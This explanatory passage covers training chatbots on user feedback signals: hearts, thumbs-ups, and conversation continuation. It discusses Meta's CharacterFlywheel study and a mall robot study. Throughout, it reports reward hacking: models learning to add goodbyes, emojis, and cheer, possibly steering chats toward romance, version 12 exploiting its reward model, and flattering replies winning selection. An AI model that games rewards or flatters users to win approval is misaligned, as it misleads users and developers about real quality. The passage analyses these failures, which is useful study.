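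However, the goodbyes can't explain most of the increase in hearts. If a reply with "bye" earns twice as many hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent adds only about 2 per cent to the total number of hearts. The rest of the increase probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may well value warmth for its own sake. Hearts are a worse guide for factual questions, because the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

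### Why CharacterFlywheel kept thumbs out of the direct reward

Another Meta team decided against using such reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences between pairs of replies. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

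In a small study, the thumbs-up and continuation models tracked quality, as measured by the preference model, well. They produced similar results when used to compare versions, and their scores rose between versions 7 and 12. But Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons.

Users often leave an early clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. The team's training made this harder to correct because it improved one reply at a time within a fixed conversation, so a question could not earn credit for a better answer two turns later. A restaurant guide trained this way might recommend somewhere immediately instead of asking what the caller likes to eat.

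People also tend to give a thumbs-up as they end a conversation by saying thank you and good night. The predictor then associates pleasantries with approval, much as Meta's other model associated "bye" with hearts. Nie and colleagues see this as the same problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

The share of positive ratings also differs between types of conversation. Suppose 90 per cent of ratings in romantic role-play are positive, but only 60 per cent in requests for images. A model can then predict ratings fairly well from the type of conversation alone. If its predictions are used as the reward, it could even give higher scores to replies that steer an ordinary chat towards romance.

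Finally, the predictors relied too much on earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed five replies may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre sixth, so the predictor learns to estimate the user's mood instead of the quality of the latest reply.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also cause training problems that a better reward wouldn't fix. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of the conversations it was continuing.

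### The failure of version 12

The team tested every public version in a seven-day A/B test. It measured *engagement breadth*, based on how regularly people used the characters, and *engagement depth*, based on how much they used them if they used them at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05 per cent and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent.

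The reward models had given conflicting predictions. One, trained on public conversations, scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas the rate for successful versions was 50 to 65 per cent. Another, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the first reward model. They now treat a large disagreement between the two as a warning, and they aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and no more than 65.

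These reward models predicted annotators' preferences, so version 12 shows the danger of optimising too hard for any learned reward, not a fault specific to thumbs ratings. The team also blamed excessive emojis, but version 11 also used many and did well. The 65 per cent limit is based on one clear failure among eight public versions, so it may not apply to other systems.

After this failure, the team used the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help select training examples. As in the training on hearts, the best-scoring of several replies became an example to imitate, but only if its score was high enough. This method, called *rejection sampling*, can select only replies that the model already produces. If 1 per cent of the model's replies are flattering and it writes four per message, one round could select a flattering reply for only about 4 per cent of messages, even if flattering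 replies always scored highest.

Further rounds can increase reward hacking again, so the method slows it but doesn't prevent it. Han and colleagues repeated the selection throughout training, and the share of replies with "bye" roughly quadrupled.

Engagement increased in seven of the eight public versions, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. In one comparison, engagement depth was 10.6 per cent higher with a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations than with one trained on prompts from earlier versions. This suggests that it helps to train on the current system's own conversations, even though the reward came mainly from annotators.

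The focus on engagement may have made the model worse at other tasks. Before the public launch, version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0 per cent for the Llama model it was based on. Engagement also doesn't show whether people benefited. Someone may spend more time with a character because they enjoy its company or because they find it hard to stop.

### Visitors' ratings against observers' judgements

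Developers could avoid some of these problems by having outsiders judge the conversation, since the agent has less opportunity to please someone it isn't talking to. The shopping-mall robot of 2026 allows a comparison between users' and outsiders' judgments, though only of speaking styles. Visitors gave their ratings on a tablet, while three of the researchers watched by camera and voted on the other two rewards, which were for a proper ending and for at least two turns.

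Visitors tended to give high ratings. Song and colleagues set the threshold for success at 6 because their earlier field studies had shown that counting a 5 as a success would make most encounters successful. People who approached the robot alone also gave lower ratings than groups did. If a robot worked mostly with groups one week and with single visitors the next, the drop in ratings could look like a decline in its performance.

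The observers' judgements were not affected by visitors' generosity, but they were narrow. Rewarding proper endings led the robot to favour normal-speed, concise speech, perhaps because a short answer lets people finish and leave. Rewarding two turns led it to favour both slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech. None of the three rewards measured whether visitors found the shop they were looking for.

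The researchers also ran the robot with styles chosen at random, and the overall success rates were almost the same. This casts doubt on how much the robot gained from any of these rewards.

| Measure of success | Robot that learned from this measure | Styles chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's rating of 6 or 7 | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Proper ending | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| At least two turns | 57.0% | 57.8% |

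Song and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because they ran the random version mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays. The results for fast, detailed speech suggest that the visitors differed. Speaking this way led to a proper ending in 35 of 74 random encounters, but in none of the eight where the learning robot tried it. At the random version's success rate, eight failures in a row would happen less than once in 100 attempts. The study therefore doesn't show that learning from visitors' ratings or observers' judgements made the robot perform better than it did when choosing at random.
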